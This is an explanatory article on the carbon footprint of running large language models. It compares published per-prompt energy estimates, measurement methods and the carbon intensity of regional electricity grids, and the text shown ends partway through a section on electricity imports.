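# The carbon footprint of running large language models in different places: electricity supply against hardware efficiency

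## What is the carbon footprint of one answer from a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, such as the answers people get from ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Running one takes electricity, and generating electricity usually releases carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases. The carbon footprint of an answer is the amount of these gases released to produce it. This includes emissions from the power stations that supplied the electricity and a share of the emissions from the factories that made the computers.

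A company first trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the program predicts text well. It then runs the trained model whenever somebody asks something, which is called inference. One prompt and its answer make up one request. Training also has a carbon footprint. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a literature review, describes a way to include training by dividing its emissions among all the requests the model will ever serve. Nobody knows in advance how many requests that will be, and the formula below leaves training out.

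Models handle text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An English token is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so a 300-word answer is roughly 400 tokens. The computer processes all the prompt's tokens at once, then generates the answer one token at a time, with each new token depending on all the tokens before it. These two phases load the chip differently, according to *The Cost of Context* (2026). Processing the prompt fully uses the chip's arithmetic units and draws high power, but finishes quickly. Generating the answer draws less power but takes many more steps, and the chip spends most of its time in this phase loading data from memory.

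A long answer uses more electricity than a short one, even when the prompt is short. An answer that looks short can also use more, because reasoning models generate intermediate tokens that the user never sees. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* that a model's energy use per token varies with the length of the prompt and the answer, the chip, and the number of requests the chip handles together.

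### From the chip to the power station

Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips such as GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs, which do many calculations at once. Accelerators are installed in servers, along with ordinary processors and memory. The servers are kept in racks in a data centre, a building that also holds storage, network and cooling equipment. The data centre normally takes its electricity from a grid, the network of power stations and lines that supplies a region.

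Electricity grids use different energy sources. A fossil-heavy grid gets most of its electricity from coal, gas or oil. A low-carbon grid gets most of it from hydro, wind, solar or nuclear power; if little of that is nuclear, "renewable-heavy" is more precise. A partly decarbonised grid gets a large share from both fossil and low-carbon sources. An accelerator uses the same amount of electricity for the same computation on any of these grids.

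Watts measure power, the rate at which a device uses electricity, and watt-hours (Wh) measure energy, the total it uses over time. *Measuring electricity*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40-watt light bulb left on for five hours, which uses 200 Wh, or 0.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Research on chips often uses a smaller unit, the joule, which is one watt for one second. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.

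Analysts measure emissions in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e). Some greenhouse gases warm the climate much more than others, so analysts multiply the mass of each gas by its global warming potential, which is one for carbon dioxide, and add up the results. The conversion depends on the chosen time horizon because some gases stay in the atmosphere much longer than others, according to *Carbon dioxide equivalent*, an explainer from the engineering association IEEE. Some published figures cover only carbon dioxide.

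### The formula

The footprint of one request has four terms:

*emissions per request = equipment energy × PUE × carbon intensity + embodied emissions per request*

Multiplying the first three gives the operational emissions, those from generating the electricity. The formula follows the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, which has since become an international standard. The foundation, an industry body whose members include Google and Microsoft, writes it more compactly as energy times carbon intensity, plus embodied emissions, per unit of whatever the software delivers. For language models, the foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* allows that unit to be a token. A request is closer to what a person asks for. In the worked example that accompanies the foundation's *Introducing GSF Reference Implementations*, a single question sets off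 three calls to a model, and the whole chain counts as one request.

Equipment energy is the electricity that the computing hardware uses for the request. *Breaking the ICE* (Sikand, Mehra and colleagues, 2025) calculates it from the number of devices, the power each one draws and the time they run. For example, a server that draws 1,000 watts and spends 0.8 seconds on one request uses 800 joules, or 0.22 Wh. Real servers work on many requests at once, so an operator adds up the energy over a period such as a day and divides by the number of requests served. The total should include idle machines kept ready for requests, since the foundation counts all hardware reserved for the software, not only the hardware in use.

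Power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for the electricity used by the rest of the building. It is the data centre's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, so a value of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Cooling accounts for much of the difference between data centres. It takes about 7% of the electricity in efficient very large data centres and over 30% in the less efficient ones that ordinary companies run, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. In the survey behind the Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), the average facility had a PUE of 1.52. The average falls to 1.36 when larger sites get more weight, and new large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. Google's whole fleet averages 1.09, according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and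 colleagues, 2025). Going from the industry's average building to Google's would cut the electricity behind a request by a factor of about 1.4. There isn't much more to gain beyond that, because PUE cannot go below 1.0.

Carbon intensity, the term that depends on the grid, is the number of grams of CO2e, or sometimes of CO2 alone, emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Unless stated otherwise, it means the average for the local grid, an approach known as location-based accounting. The foundation's calculation excludes a company's purchases of clean power or certificates for it, but allows a marginal emission rate in place of the average. The marginal rate is the change in emissions caused by using one more unit of electricity at a given place and time, and using it instead of the average can change the result a good deal.

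The last term, embodied emissions, covers emissions from making the hardware (and, in the foundation's definition, disposing of it), spread over the work the hardware does in its life. In the foundation's example, a device has 1,000 kg of embodied emissions and a life of four years, so reserving it for one hour accounts for about 28 g, which is divided among the requests handled in that hour.

### Why the terms multiply

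The first term is the energy the equipment uses per request, in kilowatt-hours. The second, PUE, is the number of kilowatt-hours the building draws from the grid for each kilowatt-hour the equipment uses, and it is a little more than one. The third is the number of grams power stations emit per kilowatt-hour from the grid. Multiplying the three cancels the kilowatt-hours and leaves grams per request.

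Halving any one of these three factors halves the operational emissions, whatever the other two are. A chip that does the same work with half the electricity therefore reduces them as much as a grid with half the carbon intensity. PUE cannot fall below 1, so it can be halved only in a building where it is 2 or more. The embodied emissions are not multiplied by these factors because they happened before the request arrived, and cleaner electricity at the data centre cannot undo them.

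Google's figure for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant is 0.24 Wh, enough to keep the 40-watt bulb lit for 22 seconds. The figure already includes the overhead of the building, so multiplying it by PUE would count the cooling twice. On a grid with an intensity of 350 g/kWh, a request that uses this much electricity emits 0.00024 kWh × 350 g/kWh = 0.084 g. The table repeats the calculation for three illustrative grids, first with the hardware as it is and then with hardware that needs half the energy.

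| Grid | Carbon intensity (g CO2e/kWh) | Operational emissions at 0.24 Wh (g CO2e) | Operational emissions at 0.12 Wh (g CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-carbon | 30 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Partly decarbonised | 350 | 0.084 | 0.042 |
| Fossil-heavy | 700 | 0.17 | 0.084 |

The intensities are round numbers, but realistic. The middle value is close to 345 g/kWh, the 2024 average that Elsworth and colleagues give for the grids behind Google's data centres, although that figure blends many different grids. The high and low values can be compared with those of two Canadian provinces. *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of about 627 g/kWh for Alberta, which burns mainly gas and coal, and about 65 g/kWh for Ontario, which relies on nuclear and hydroelectric power.

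Efficient hardware cuts emissions by the same percentage on every row of the table, but it saves about 0.004 g per request on the low-carbon grid and 0.084 g on the fossil-heavy one. *RequestRouter* (2026), a paper on serving models from a single GPU, makes the same point about its own method, which cut the energy per token to 0.48 of the comparison value. Operational emissions also fall to 0.48 of the comparison value on any grid, but the absolute saving grows in proportion to the grid's carbon intensity. Two engineers can therefore disagree, without either making an arithmetic error, about whether a more efficient chip is worth much in a place like Ontario, because one is quoting percentages and the other grams.

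### The claim about grids and chips

Al Mamun and colleagues conclude that grid carbon intensity is the "primary determinant" of the emissions of inference. Taken as a statement about the formula, this can't be right, because no factor in a multiplication outranks another. A factor of two is a factor of two wherever it comes from. What can differ is how widely each factor varies in the real world, and on that reading the claim makes sense. It can be put exactly:

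*Between two places, the ratio of their carbon intensities is usually larger than the ratio of energy per request that better hardware gives.*

Suppose a model runs on more efficient hardware on a dirtier grid and on less efficient hardware on a cleaner grid. Leaving aside any difference in PUE, the same answer has lower operational emissions on the dirtier grid only if the ratio of the energy used by the less efficient hardware to that used by the more efficient hardware exceeds the ratio of the dirtier grid's carbon intensity to the cleaner grid's. The intensities at the two ends of the table differ by a factor of 23, so hardware on the fossil-heavy grid would have to be 23 times as efficient to match the emissions on the cleanest grid. Between the middle grid and the fossil-heavy one, the factor is only 2.

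Al Mamun and colleagues ran the same coding problems through the same models on a machine in Alberta and a machine in Ontario. The Ontario machine used 2.1 times as much electricity per problem, but its estimated emissions were 78% lower because Alberta's electricity was 9.6 times as carbon-intensive. This comparison covers only one pair of machines, in two provinces with very different power supplies, so it can't show what usually happens.

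The formula can't show whether the word "usually" is justified. That depends on how much carbon intensity differs between the grids where data centres actually stand, and how much energy efficiency differs between the accelerators companies actually use. Carbon intensity can vary a lot. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (Bernhard, 2026) reports more than tenfold variation across grid regions and across the day, though for marginal emission rates rather than the averages in the table. But any two grids may still be close. The ratio between a grid at 350 g/kWh and a neighbour at 300 is less than 1.2, so a chip that needs a quarter less energy for the same answer would cut emissions more than moving to the cleaner grid.

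The claim also compares the grid only with hardware. Energy per request also falls when a company switches to a smaller model or when answers get shorter, and neither change needs a new chip. Someone could accept the claim and still think that the choice of model matters more than the choice of place.

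## How is the energy behind one answer measured or estimated?

Equipment energy is the hardest term in the formula for an outsider to find. Only the company that runs a model can both meter its machines and count the requests they served. Everyone else has to run a freely available model on their own hardware, or work backwards from what a commercial service shows its users. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy used by AI tasks. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, even after Bahi adjusted them to a common measurement boundary (the list of things whose energy a figure includes).

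### Metering in production

Elsworth and colleagues could use the power sensors and job records of Google's own fleet. They first listed every model behind the Gemini app, including the supporting ones that rank, classify and route prompts. Job records showed which machines ran each model and for how long. Sensors on the power supplies gave the power of the accelerators and of the host, the ordinary processor and memory that the accelerators need in order to run. For each machine and hour they then calculated:

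*total energy = machine power × time allocated to the model × PUE*

*overhead energy = machine power × time allocated to the model × (PUE − 1)*

*idle energy = idle power × idle time*

*active energy = total energy − overhead energy − idle energy*

They added these up over all machines and hours, and split the active energy between accelerators and host in proportion to the power each drew. They divided the total by the number of prompts in the same period to get the energy per prompt. The period was at least a day, so prompts still running when it began or ended had a negligible effect.

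The 0.24 Wh given earlier for the median text prompt in May 2025 consists of 0.14 Wh for the accelerators, 0.06 Wh for the host, 0.02 Wh for idle machines and 0.02 Wh for the building's overhead. Google keeps the idle machines ready for surges in traffic and for breakdowns.

The same study gives a a lower figure of 0.10 Wh from a narrower method that imitates a typical laboratory benchmark. This method counts only the energy used by the accelerators, which lowers the estimate from 0.24 Wh to 0.14 Wh. It also uses data only from the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, where the accelerators are busier, which lowers the estimate further to 0.10 Wh.

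Elsworth and colleagues chose a median because a small share of prompts uses far more energy than the rest. Some of these prompts are very long, and others go to models with so little traffic that their machines are underused. Such prompts would raise an average by an amount that changes over time. The team calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and counted prompts up the list until they reached half of the total. The published figure for the "median prompt" is the average for the model at that point, not the median of individually metered prompts.

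Suppose a light model answers 60% of prompts at 0.2 Wh each and a heavy one answers 40% at 2 Wh each. The median is then 0.2 Wh and the mean is 0.92 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would leave out more than three quarters of the electricity used. Google has published neither the mean nor the distribution, so nobody outside the company can work out Gemini's total consumption from the median of 0.24 Wh.

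Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, praises the study's detail but points out that it never defines a prompt precisely and gives no figures per token. The study covers only text prompts in the Gemini app, so it leaves out the AI answers in Google Search and the models Google sells to developers. It also excludes training, external networks and users' devices.

### Benchmarks and software meters

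In a benchmark, researchers run an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download, on a chip of their choice. They send it a fixed set of requests, record the power and divide the energy used by the number of answers or tokens. They know the chip, the model and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together. However, the test requests aren't real traffic, and researchers can't test a closed model such as GPT-5 this way. The result also leaves out the energy used by idle machines kept in reserve and often by the rest of the data centre.

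Even with the same model and chip, the measured energy depends on the settings. In AI Energy Score, a public ranking of models, the GPU handles one request at a time so that results are comparable. Elsworth and colleagues expect this to overstate the energy, because it leaves the accelerators less busy than in a real service. The ML.ENERGY benchmark, which tests each model with many batch sizes and numbers of GPUs, comes closer to real serving. In *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, Llopis-Garcia (2026) considered only the benchmark's settings that deliver at least 20 tokens per second to each user. The average energy per token across these settings was 2.1 to 2.9 times that of the most efficient one.

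Software meters record energy use on the machine where a model already runs. CodeCarbon, a popular open-source meter, tracks the energy used by components such as the GPU, processor and memory while a program runs, then multiplies it by the carbon intensity of the region's electricity to estimate emissions. Boettiger describes metering on a cluster of GPU machines, where software reads the power sensor in each GPU, adds up the watts for each machine, and assigns them to whichever model the machine is serving at that moment.

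Measuring energy this way therefore requires access to the machine. Sikand and colleagues note that this rules out models that a company rents out over the internet, and that the result arrives only after the model has answered. The meter also doesn't measure cooling, and a figure from a lightly used machine can be far from that of a busy service. According to Elsworth and colleagues, researchers who used CodeCarbon on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (its internal numbers), found an average of about 4 Wh per prompt over 18 days, but their machines handled prompts one by one.

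To avoid installing anything, Sikand and colleagues predicted a request's energy from published benchmark results. Their predictions were off by 15% on average across 46 test cases. All 46 cases assumed one request at a time, so the error could be much larger for a busy commercial service.

### Estimates from response speed

For closed models, an outsider can still time the answers. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated the energy of 30 models from two public measurements, the wait for the first token and the number of tokens per second after that:

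*energy = (wait for first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second) × power per request × PUE*

The time a request takes can be observed, but its power draw has to be estimated from assumptions about hardware. Jegham and colleagues assume that most OpenAI and Anthropic models run on servers with eight Nvidia H100 or H200 GPUs, since US companies have bought these chips in large numbers. They assign one GPU to small models and all eight to large ones. They treat OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models as large because the companies don't disclose their size.

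Jegham and colleagues also used response speed to infer which chip a model ran on. GPT-4o mini answered more slowly than the larger GPT-4o, and more slowly through OpenAI's service than through Microsoft's, so they concluded that OpenAI was running it on older A100 chips. That may be right, but an overloaded service on newer chips could be similarly slow.

Jegham and colleagues take utilisation from published hardware tests. For a large model, they assume that the GPUs draw 45–60% of their maximum power, that the rest of the server draws half of its maximum, and that eight requests share the server. A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW, including 5.6 kW for the GPUs, so each request accounts for about 0.65 kW. Multiplying by Microsoft's PUE of 1.12 gives about 1 Wh for an answer that takes five seconds.

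The latest version of the study, from November 2025, estimates that a prompt of 10,000 tokens with an answer of 1,500 uses 0.44 Wh on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 29 Wh, about 65 times as much, on DeepSeek-R1 running on the Chinese developer's own servers. Some of this difference must be real, because DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger model and writes long hidden reasoning. But the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 on Microsoft's servers is only 7.4 Wh. The calculation uses the same rated power for both servers, and the difference in PUE explains a factor of just 1.13. The remaining factor of about 3.5 comes entirely from slower responses on the developer's servers. The difference between Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B is even stranger. They have the same number of parameters, and the study assumes the same cloud company and type of server for both, yet it estimates 19.2 Wh for Llama 3.1 and 1.4 Wh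 for Llama 3.3 on the long prompt.

A slower answer can use less energy. A provider that puts 32 requests on a server instead of eight will probably answer each one more slowly but use less energy per request. The formula would still assign each request an eighth of the server, now over a longer time, so its estimate would rise when actual energy use per request had fallen. Jegham and colleagues tested how much batch size matters for GPT-4o. Going from four requests to eight cut the energy per prompt by about 45%, and going from eight to 16 cut it by another 43%. Across the range of batch sizes they consider realistic, the result changes by a factor of about three. Their published error margins reflect only the variation in response times and leave out the uncertainty about batch size.

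The researchers compared their estimates with two company figures. They estimated 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o prompt. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, but he didn't say what it includes, so this comparison is a weak test. The French company Mistral published a figure of 1.14 g CO2e for a 400-token answer, and the researchers estimated 1.09 g.

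Other outside estimates start from the size of the model. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* puts a typical GPT-4o query at roughly 0.3 Wh. Epoch AI considers an older, widely quoted figure of 3 Wh too high because models and chips have improved since early 2023 and because it assumed too many tokens. Lavista Ferres and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for a very large model in an efficient data centre, with half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Bahi counts five estimates for ordinary chat services, including Google's and OpenAI's, that all lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The order of magnitude for short chat answers therefore seems fairly secure, but differences between individual providers are much less certain. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, estimated the energy per token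 of one open model on 19 commercial services and found a 3.4-fold range, but they too calculated it from rated power, assumed utilisation and speed.

EcoLogits is an open-source tool that software developers add to an application to estimate the footprint of every call to a model. Llopis-Garcia reports that since November 2025 it has taken its energy per token from the ML.ENERGY benchmark. It then adds the energy used by the rest of the server and the building, and a share of the footprint of manufacturing the hardware. For a closed model, it uses a range of possible sizes and gives a minimum and maximum estimate. It counts energy only for output tokens, so it underestimates the footprint of a request with a very long prompt and a short answer.

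### Simulating the machine

Özcan, Wiesner and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Energy Consumption and Carbon Emissions of LLM Inference via Simulations*, estimated energy entirely by simulation. They used Vidur, a simulator that works out how long each batch of requests would take and how much arithmetic the GPU would do, as a share of its theoretical peak. They convert this share into watts with a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. For Nvidia's A100, the curve runs from 100 W when idle to 400 W at 45% of peak arithmetic, and reaches about 285 W halfway to that point. They chose the shape of the curve by judgement and haven't checked the results against measured power, so the simulator is better for comparing batch sizes or numbers of GPUs than for finding the true energy of a request.

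A second program, Vessim, matches the simulated power minute by minute with solar output, a battery and the grid's carbon intensity. In the team's example, 400,000 requests to a model with 7 billion parameters in northern California used 5.90 kWh, or about 0.015 Wh each, excluding the host. Solar panels with a capacity of 600 W and a small battery offset 69.2% of the emissions. This percentage depends mostly on the size of the panels relative to the workload, and is a poor guide to what a real data centre could achieve.

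### Why figures for the same model disagree

Elsworth and colleagues compare two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B that differ by a factor of six. One gives about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour (1.7 Wh per prompt) and the other about 3,600 (0.28 Wh per prompt). They attribute the gap to different assumptions and boundaries. They use "boundary" broadly, to include how busy the accelerators are as well as which equipment the measurement covers.

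The equipment alone probably can't explain a factor of six. In Google's data, the whole system uses 1.72 times as much energy as the accelerators alone. Bahi applied that factor to Google's narrow figure of 0.10 Wh and got 0.17 Wh, still well short of 0.24 Wh. The rest of the gap arises because the machines behind the narrow figure were busier, and counting more components can't correct for that. Most published estimates leave something out. Of the 132 energy values in Bahi's database, 127 count the accelerators and 94 fully count the building's overhead, but only Google's fully counts idle machines.

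Errors in the energy estimate matter less when comparing places than when comparing chips. If the same request runs on the same hardware in Alberta and in Ontario, any error in its energy changes both results by the same proportion, so the ratio of emissions is still right. But if the energy figure for one chip counts only the accelerator and the figure for another counts the whole data centre, the first chip can seem 1.7 times as efficient when there is no difference.

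### Rules for reporting

The Green Software Foundation's SCI for AI specification addresses this by standardizing what an operator reports. It includes the energy used by idle machines, as Google's 0.24 Wh figure does. The operator still has to measure or estimate the energy using one of the methods above.

A company that only buys AI services has even less to go on, usually just a bill. Llopis-Garcia's method is for such companies, which can report these emissions among those of the goods and services they buy. It has four tiers, and the company picks one for each service according to the data it has:

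- Tier 3 uses the supplier's own carbon report for that customer. No major provider offers one at the level of a model or service with independent assurance, so this tier is empty for now.
- Tier 2a uses exact token counts from the bill.
- Tier 2b estimates the tokens from the number of messages or user accounts.
- Tier 1 multiplies the money spent by an average emission factor for computer services. The result is 1.7 to 12.3 times the token-based one, and it stays the same if the company switches to a smaller model or a cleaner region.

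In both token-based tiers, a fresh prompt token counts as 30% of an output token. A cached token, for which the provider has kept the intermediate results from an earlier request, counts as 5%. Llopis-Garcia takes the GPU energy from the ML.ENERGY benchmark and multiplies it by 1.50 for the rest of the server, 1.10 for idle machines and 1.20 for the building. The resulting estimate for a 400-token answer to a prompt of similar length is about 0.09 Wh on a mid-sized model and 0.35 Wh on one of the largest. The method then adds emissions from manufacturing, data centre construction and a share of training.

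Published estimates that could describe a mid-sized model are 2.4 to 7.2 times the method's value, and Llopis-Garcia thinks the method is more likely to underestimate than overestimate energy for models of that size. Nobody has tested it against metered energy. The method is also weak for closed models, because their size class often has to be inferred from the vendor's product names, with "mini" taken to mean small and "pro" medium.

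### Long reasoning and agents

Most of these figures are for a short question and a short answer. Bahi also gives reference values for heavier tasks. Each value is the median of selected estimates and includes the energy used by the host and the building, but not by idle machines.

| Task | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 5 |
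| Chat about a long document (10,000 tokens) | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 2 |
| Very long prompt (100,000 tokens) | 40 | none given | 1 |
| One task for an agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |
| One session with a coding agent | 321 | 41–1,200 | 2 |

Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning value come from Jegham and colleagues, so that value depends on their assumptions about batch size and hardware. They estimate that a medium-length GPT-5 query uses 2.3 Wh with minimal reasoning and 17 Wh with high reasoning. Llopis-Garcia cites measurements on open models from AI Energy Score, in which models with reasoning used on average about 30 times as much GPU energy as models without it.

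An agent is a program that lets a model work through a task in many steps, such as editing code, running tests and reading the results. At each step the model receives the whole history again. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from the coding agent GitHub Copilot, where the median request has 68,000 tokens of context and 247 tokens of output. Chat prompts in the same comparison have a median of 750 to 1,050 tokens. About 93% of the agent's context is cached. Cached context makes up 94.8% of all tokens in the coding sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) examines.

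No provider discloses how much energy a cached token takes. The analyst Simon Couch, one of Bahi's two sources on agents, assumes that a million output tokens take 1,950 Wh, that a fresh input token takes a fifth as much energy as an output token, and that a cached token takes a fiftieth as much. With these values, the median Copilot request uses about 4.9 Wh. Half of that goes on cached context, and only a tenth on the text the model writes. Bahi's other source, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, assumes that a cached token takes between 1% and 25% of the energy of a fresh one. With Couch's other values, that range gives 2.7 to 8.6 Wh for the same request. The uncertainty grows over a long project. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), in which agents designed an ammonia plant, estimates that the project used 6 to 116 kWh, a range that is wide mainly because of the cached tokens.

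The hardware around the GPU also accounts for a larger share of the energy when a model runs as an agent. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports measurements of a coding agent working on 50 programming tasks, using an open 27-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. A meter on the GPUs alone would have missed about 44% of the system's energy, partly because the processor keeps running commands and tests while the model waits. The whole system therefore used about 1.8 times as much energy as the GPUs. In Google's chat service, the accelerators and host together used 1.4 times as much as the accelerators alone. The study ran a single agent on one task at a time, and a provider that shares its machines among many users might reduce this overhead.

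Agents can also be a wasteful way to do a simple job. In the tests in *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), a model asked directly took 313 seconds to sort the entries of a log file, while a team of four agents on the same workstation took nearly 14 hours. Energy use followed a similar pattern.

### Does the 2025 median still hold?

Providers have published very little since 2025. In October 2026 Bahi found per-request figures from only Google, OpenAI and Mistral, all from the summer of 2025. Mistral's figures cover emissions and water but not energy. According to Llopis-Garcia, no major provider publishes energy per token. Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, a web page that accompanies its 2026 environmental report, still uses the comparison between May 2024 and May 2025. In a footnote, Google calls this a "point-in-time analysis" and warns that the energy of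 the median prompt can change with new models and habits.

For a short text question to a chat assistant, 0.24 Wh is probably still about right, given how closely the independent estimates agree. It may be too high if models have become more efficient since. It no longer describes AI use in general well, because a median hardly changes when a few requests become very large. Google's total electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). That increase covers everything the company does, but it shows that total demand can grow even when the typical prompt uses little energy.

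Bahi's calculator includes an example day with 20 short chat answers, three reasoning answers, a long document, two images and one agent task. Together they use 176 Wh, and the agent task accounts for 85% of it. Without that task, the total would fall to about 26 Wh, but the median request would still be 0.34 Wh.

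## How clean is the electricity where data centres stand?

A grid's carbon intensity depends on the power stations that feed it. A hard-coal plant emits about 860 g CO2e per kilowatt-hour and an offshore wind farm about 10 g, according to *The Regional Climate Divide of Data Centers* (Gröger and Behrens, 2026), a study by Germany's Öko-Institut for Greenpeace. Most grids draw on many kinds of power station, so their averages lie in between.

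### From fuel mix to carbon intensity

Analysts calculate the average by multiplying each source's share of the electricity by its emissions per kilowatt-hour and adding up the results. The table shows this calculation for the world in 2025. The shares come from two publications by the energy think tank Ember, *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) and *World* (2026), and the emissions per kilowatt-hour come from Gröger and Behrens. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that all fossil electricity not generated from coal comes from efficient gas plants, and that biomass and geothermal power have the same emissions per kilowatt-hour as solar.

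| Source | Share of electricity (%) | Emissions (g CO2e/kWh) | Contribution to the average (g CO2e/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 33.0 | 860 | 283.8 |
| Gas and other fossil fuels | 24.3 | 394 | 95.7 |
| Hydropower | 14.0 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Nuclear | 8.9 | 18 | 1.6 |
| Solar | 8.7 | 57 | 5.0 |
| Wind (onshore value) | 8.5 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Other renewables | 2.6 | 57 | 1.5 |
| Total | 100 | | 389.5 |

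Coal supplies a third of the world's electricity and causes almost three quarters of the emissions from generating it. Low-carbon sources supply 43% and add only 10 g to the average carbon intensity. A grid's carbon intensity therefore depends almost entirely on how much fossil fuel its power stations burn, and on whether that fuel is coal or gas. Switching a tenth of the world's electricity from coal to gas would lower the average by about 47 g. Switching it from coal to wind would lower the average by 84 g, while switching from nuclear to wind would not change it.

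The total of 390 g is lower than the published world averages. The emission values are based largely on data from Germany's environment agency, and many coal plants elsewhere are less efficient. The table's second row also includes oil, which emits more than gas. If the world's fossil plants emit about 18% more per kilowatt-hour than the table's values, the average rises to 458 g.

### Combustion and life-cycle figures

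Ember's world average for 2025 is 458 g CO2e/kWh. The International Energy Agency (IEA) gives 435 g CO2/kWh for the same year in *Electricity 2026* (2026). The IEA counts only the carbon dioxide that power stations release when they burn fuel, so nuclear, hydro, wind and solar power all count as zero. Ember uses life-cycle values, which also include other greenhouse gases and the emissions from extracting the fuel and building the power station.

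For a gas turbine, the two methods differ by about 9%. Burning natural gas releases about 202 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of heat, so a turbine that turns 40% of the heat into electricity emits about 505 g per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Gröger and Behrens give 551 g for such a turbine, so the gas supply and the building of the plant add about 46 g to the 505 g.

A rough estimate suggests that the life-cycle method should raise the world average by about 45 g, about twice the actual gap of 23 g. Low-carbon sources account for 10 g of this, and adding 46 g to each kilowatt-hour from gas and oil contributes another 11 g. The rest is methane from coal mines, which leaked about 40 million tonnes in 2024 according to Ember. With a global warming potential of 28, that equals about 1.1 billion tonnes of CO2, or 35 g for every kilowatt-hour of electricity the world generates. Perhaps two thirds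 of the coal goes to power stations, so their share would be 24 g. The two organisations therefore probably also differ in some way that narrows the gap, such as the efficiency they assume for power stations or how they divide emissions at plants that sell both heat and electricity.

A difference of 5% hardly matters when comparing India with France, but the choice of method matters for very clean grids. With life-cycle values, coal power is 15 times as carbon-intensive as solar power and almost 290 times as carbon-intensive as hydropower. Combustion-only values count solar and hydropower as zero, so both ratios are infinite and no improvement in chips could make up for a dirtier grid. Comparisons between clean and dirty grids should therefore use life-cycle values for both.

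### Fossil-heavy, low-carbon and partly decarbonised grids

Gröger and Behrens compare locations by carbon usage effectiveness, which is PUE multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity (the second and third terms of the formula for a request). This gives the emissions per kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses. Their figures leave out companies' purchases of clean power. Dividing the figures by 1.36, a typical PUE in their study, gives a rough carbon intensity for the grid.

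| Place | Type of grid | Emissions per kWh used by computing equipment (g CO2e) | Approximate carbon intensity of the grid (g CO2e/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Fossil-heavy | 926 | 680 |
| India | Fossil-heavy | 900 | 660 |
| Poland | Fossil-heavy | 771 | 570 |
| China | Fossil-heavy | 695 | 510 |
| Texas | Partly decarbonised | 468 | 340 |
| Germany | Partly decarbonised | 430 | 320 |
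| US average | Partly decarbonised | 414 | 300 |
| Ireland | Partly decarbonised | under 400 | under 300 |
| European average | Partly decarbonised | 263 | 190 |

The last column is approximate because real buildings in the study have PUEs from 1.03 to 2.9. The IEA gives 695 g/kWh for India and 530 for China. Those figures exclude life-cycle emissions, so they should be lower than those in the table, but they are slightly higher. California, which also has a partly decarbonised grid, isn't among the big data-centre states that Gröger and Behrens list as above the US average.

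Some grids have much lower carbon intensities. Norway and Quebec get nearly all their electricity from hydropower, Sweden relies mainly on hydro, nuclear and wind, and France gets about two thirds from nuclear power. A grid similar to France's, with 68% nuclear power, 28% hydro and wind, and 4% gas, would have a carbon intensity of about 33 g/kWh if hydro and wind both count as 18 g/kWh. Almost half of that comes from gas. On a grid this clean, running a few extra gas plants through a cold month can noticeably raise the average, though it would still be far below Germany's.

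India's grid is about 20 times as carbon-intensive as a French-style grid, and Germany's is about 10 times. The differences are much smaller among partly decarbonised grids. For example, moving from Texas to a grid with average US carbon intensity would cut emissions by only about 12%.

The ratios between regions are also changing. The IEA forecasts that the carbon intensity of the European Union's electricity will fall from 170 g/kWh in 2025 to 90 g in 2030, while China's falls from 530 to 415 g. The ratio between them would rise from 3.1 to 4.6, even though the difference would shrink from 360 to 325 g, because the EU's intensity is falling faster in percentage terms. The IEA expects India's intensity to fall from 695 to 585 g and Southeast Asia's only from 640 to 615 g. If the forecast is right, it will be harder to make up for a dirtier location with a more efficient chip in 2030 than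 it is today.

### Imports, hours and seasons

Grids trade electricity, so the power stations inside a border may not be the ones that supply its data centres. Suppose a region generates 80 units of electricity at 50 g/kWh and imports 20 from a coal-heavy neighbour at 700 g/kWh. The electricity it consumes then averages 180 g/kWh, so a figure for generation alone would understate the emissions from using electricity there by a factor of more than three.

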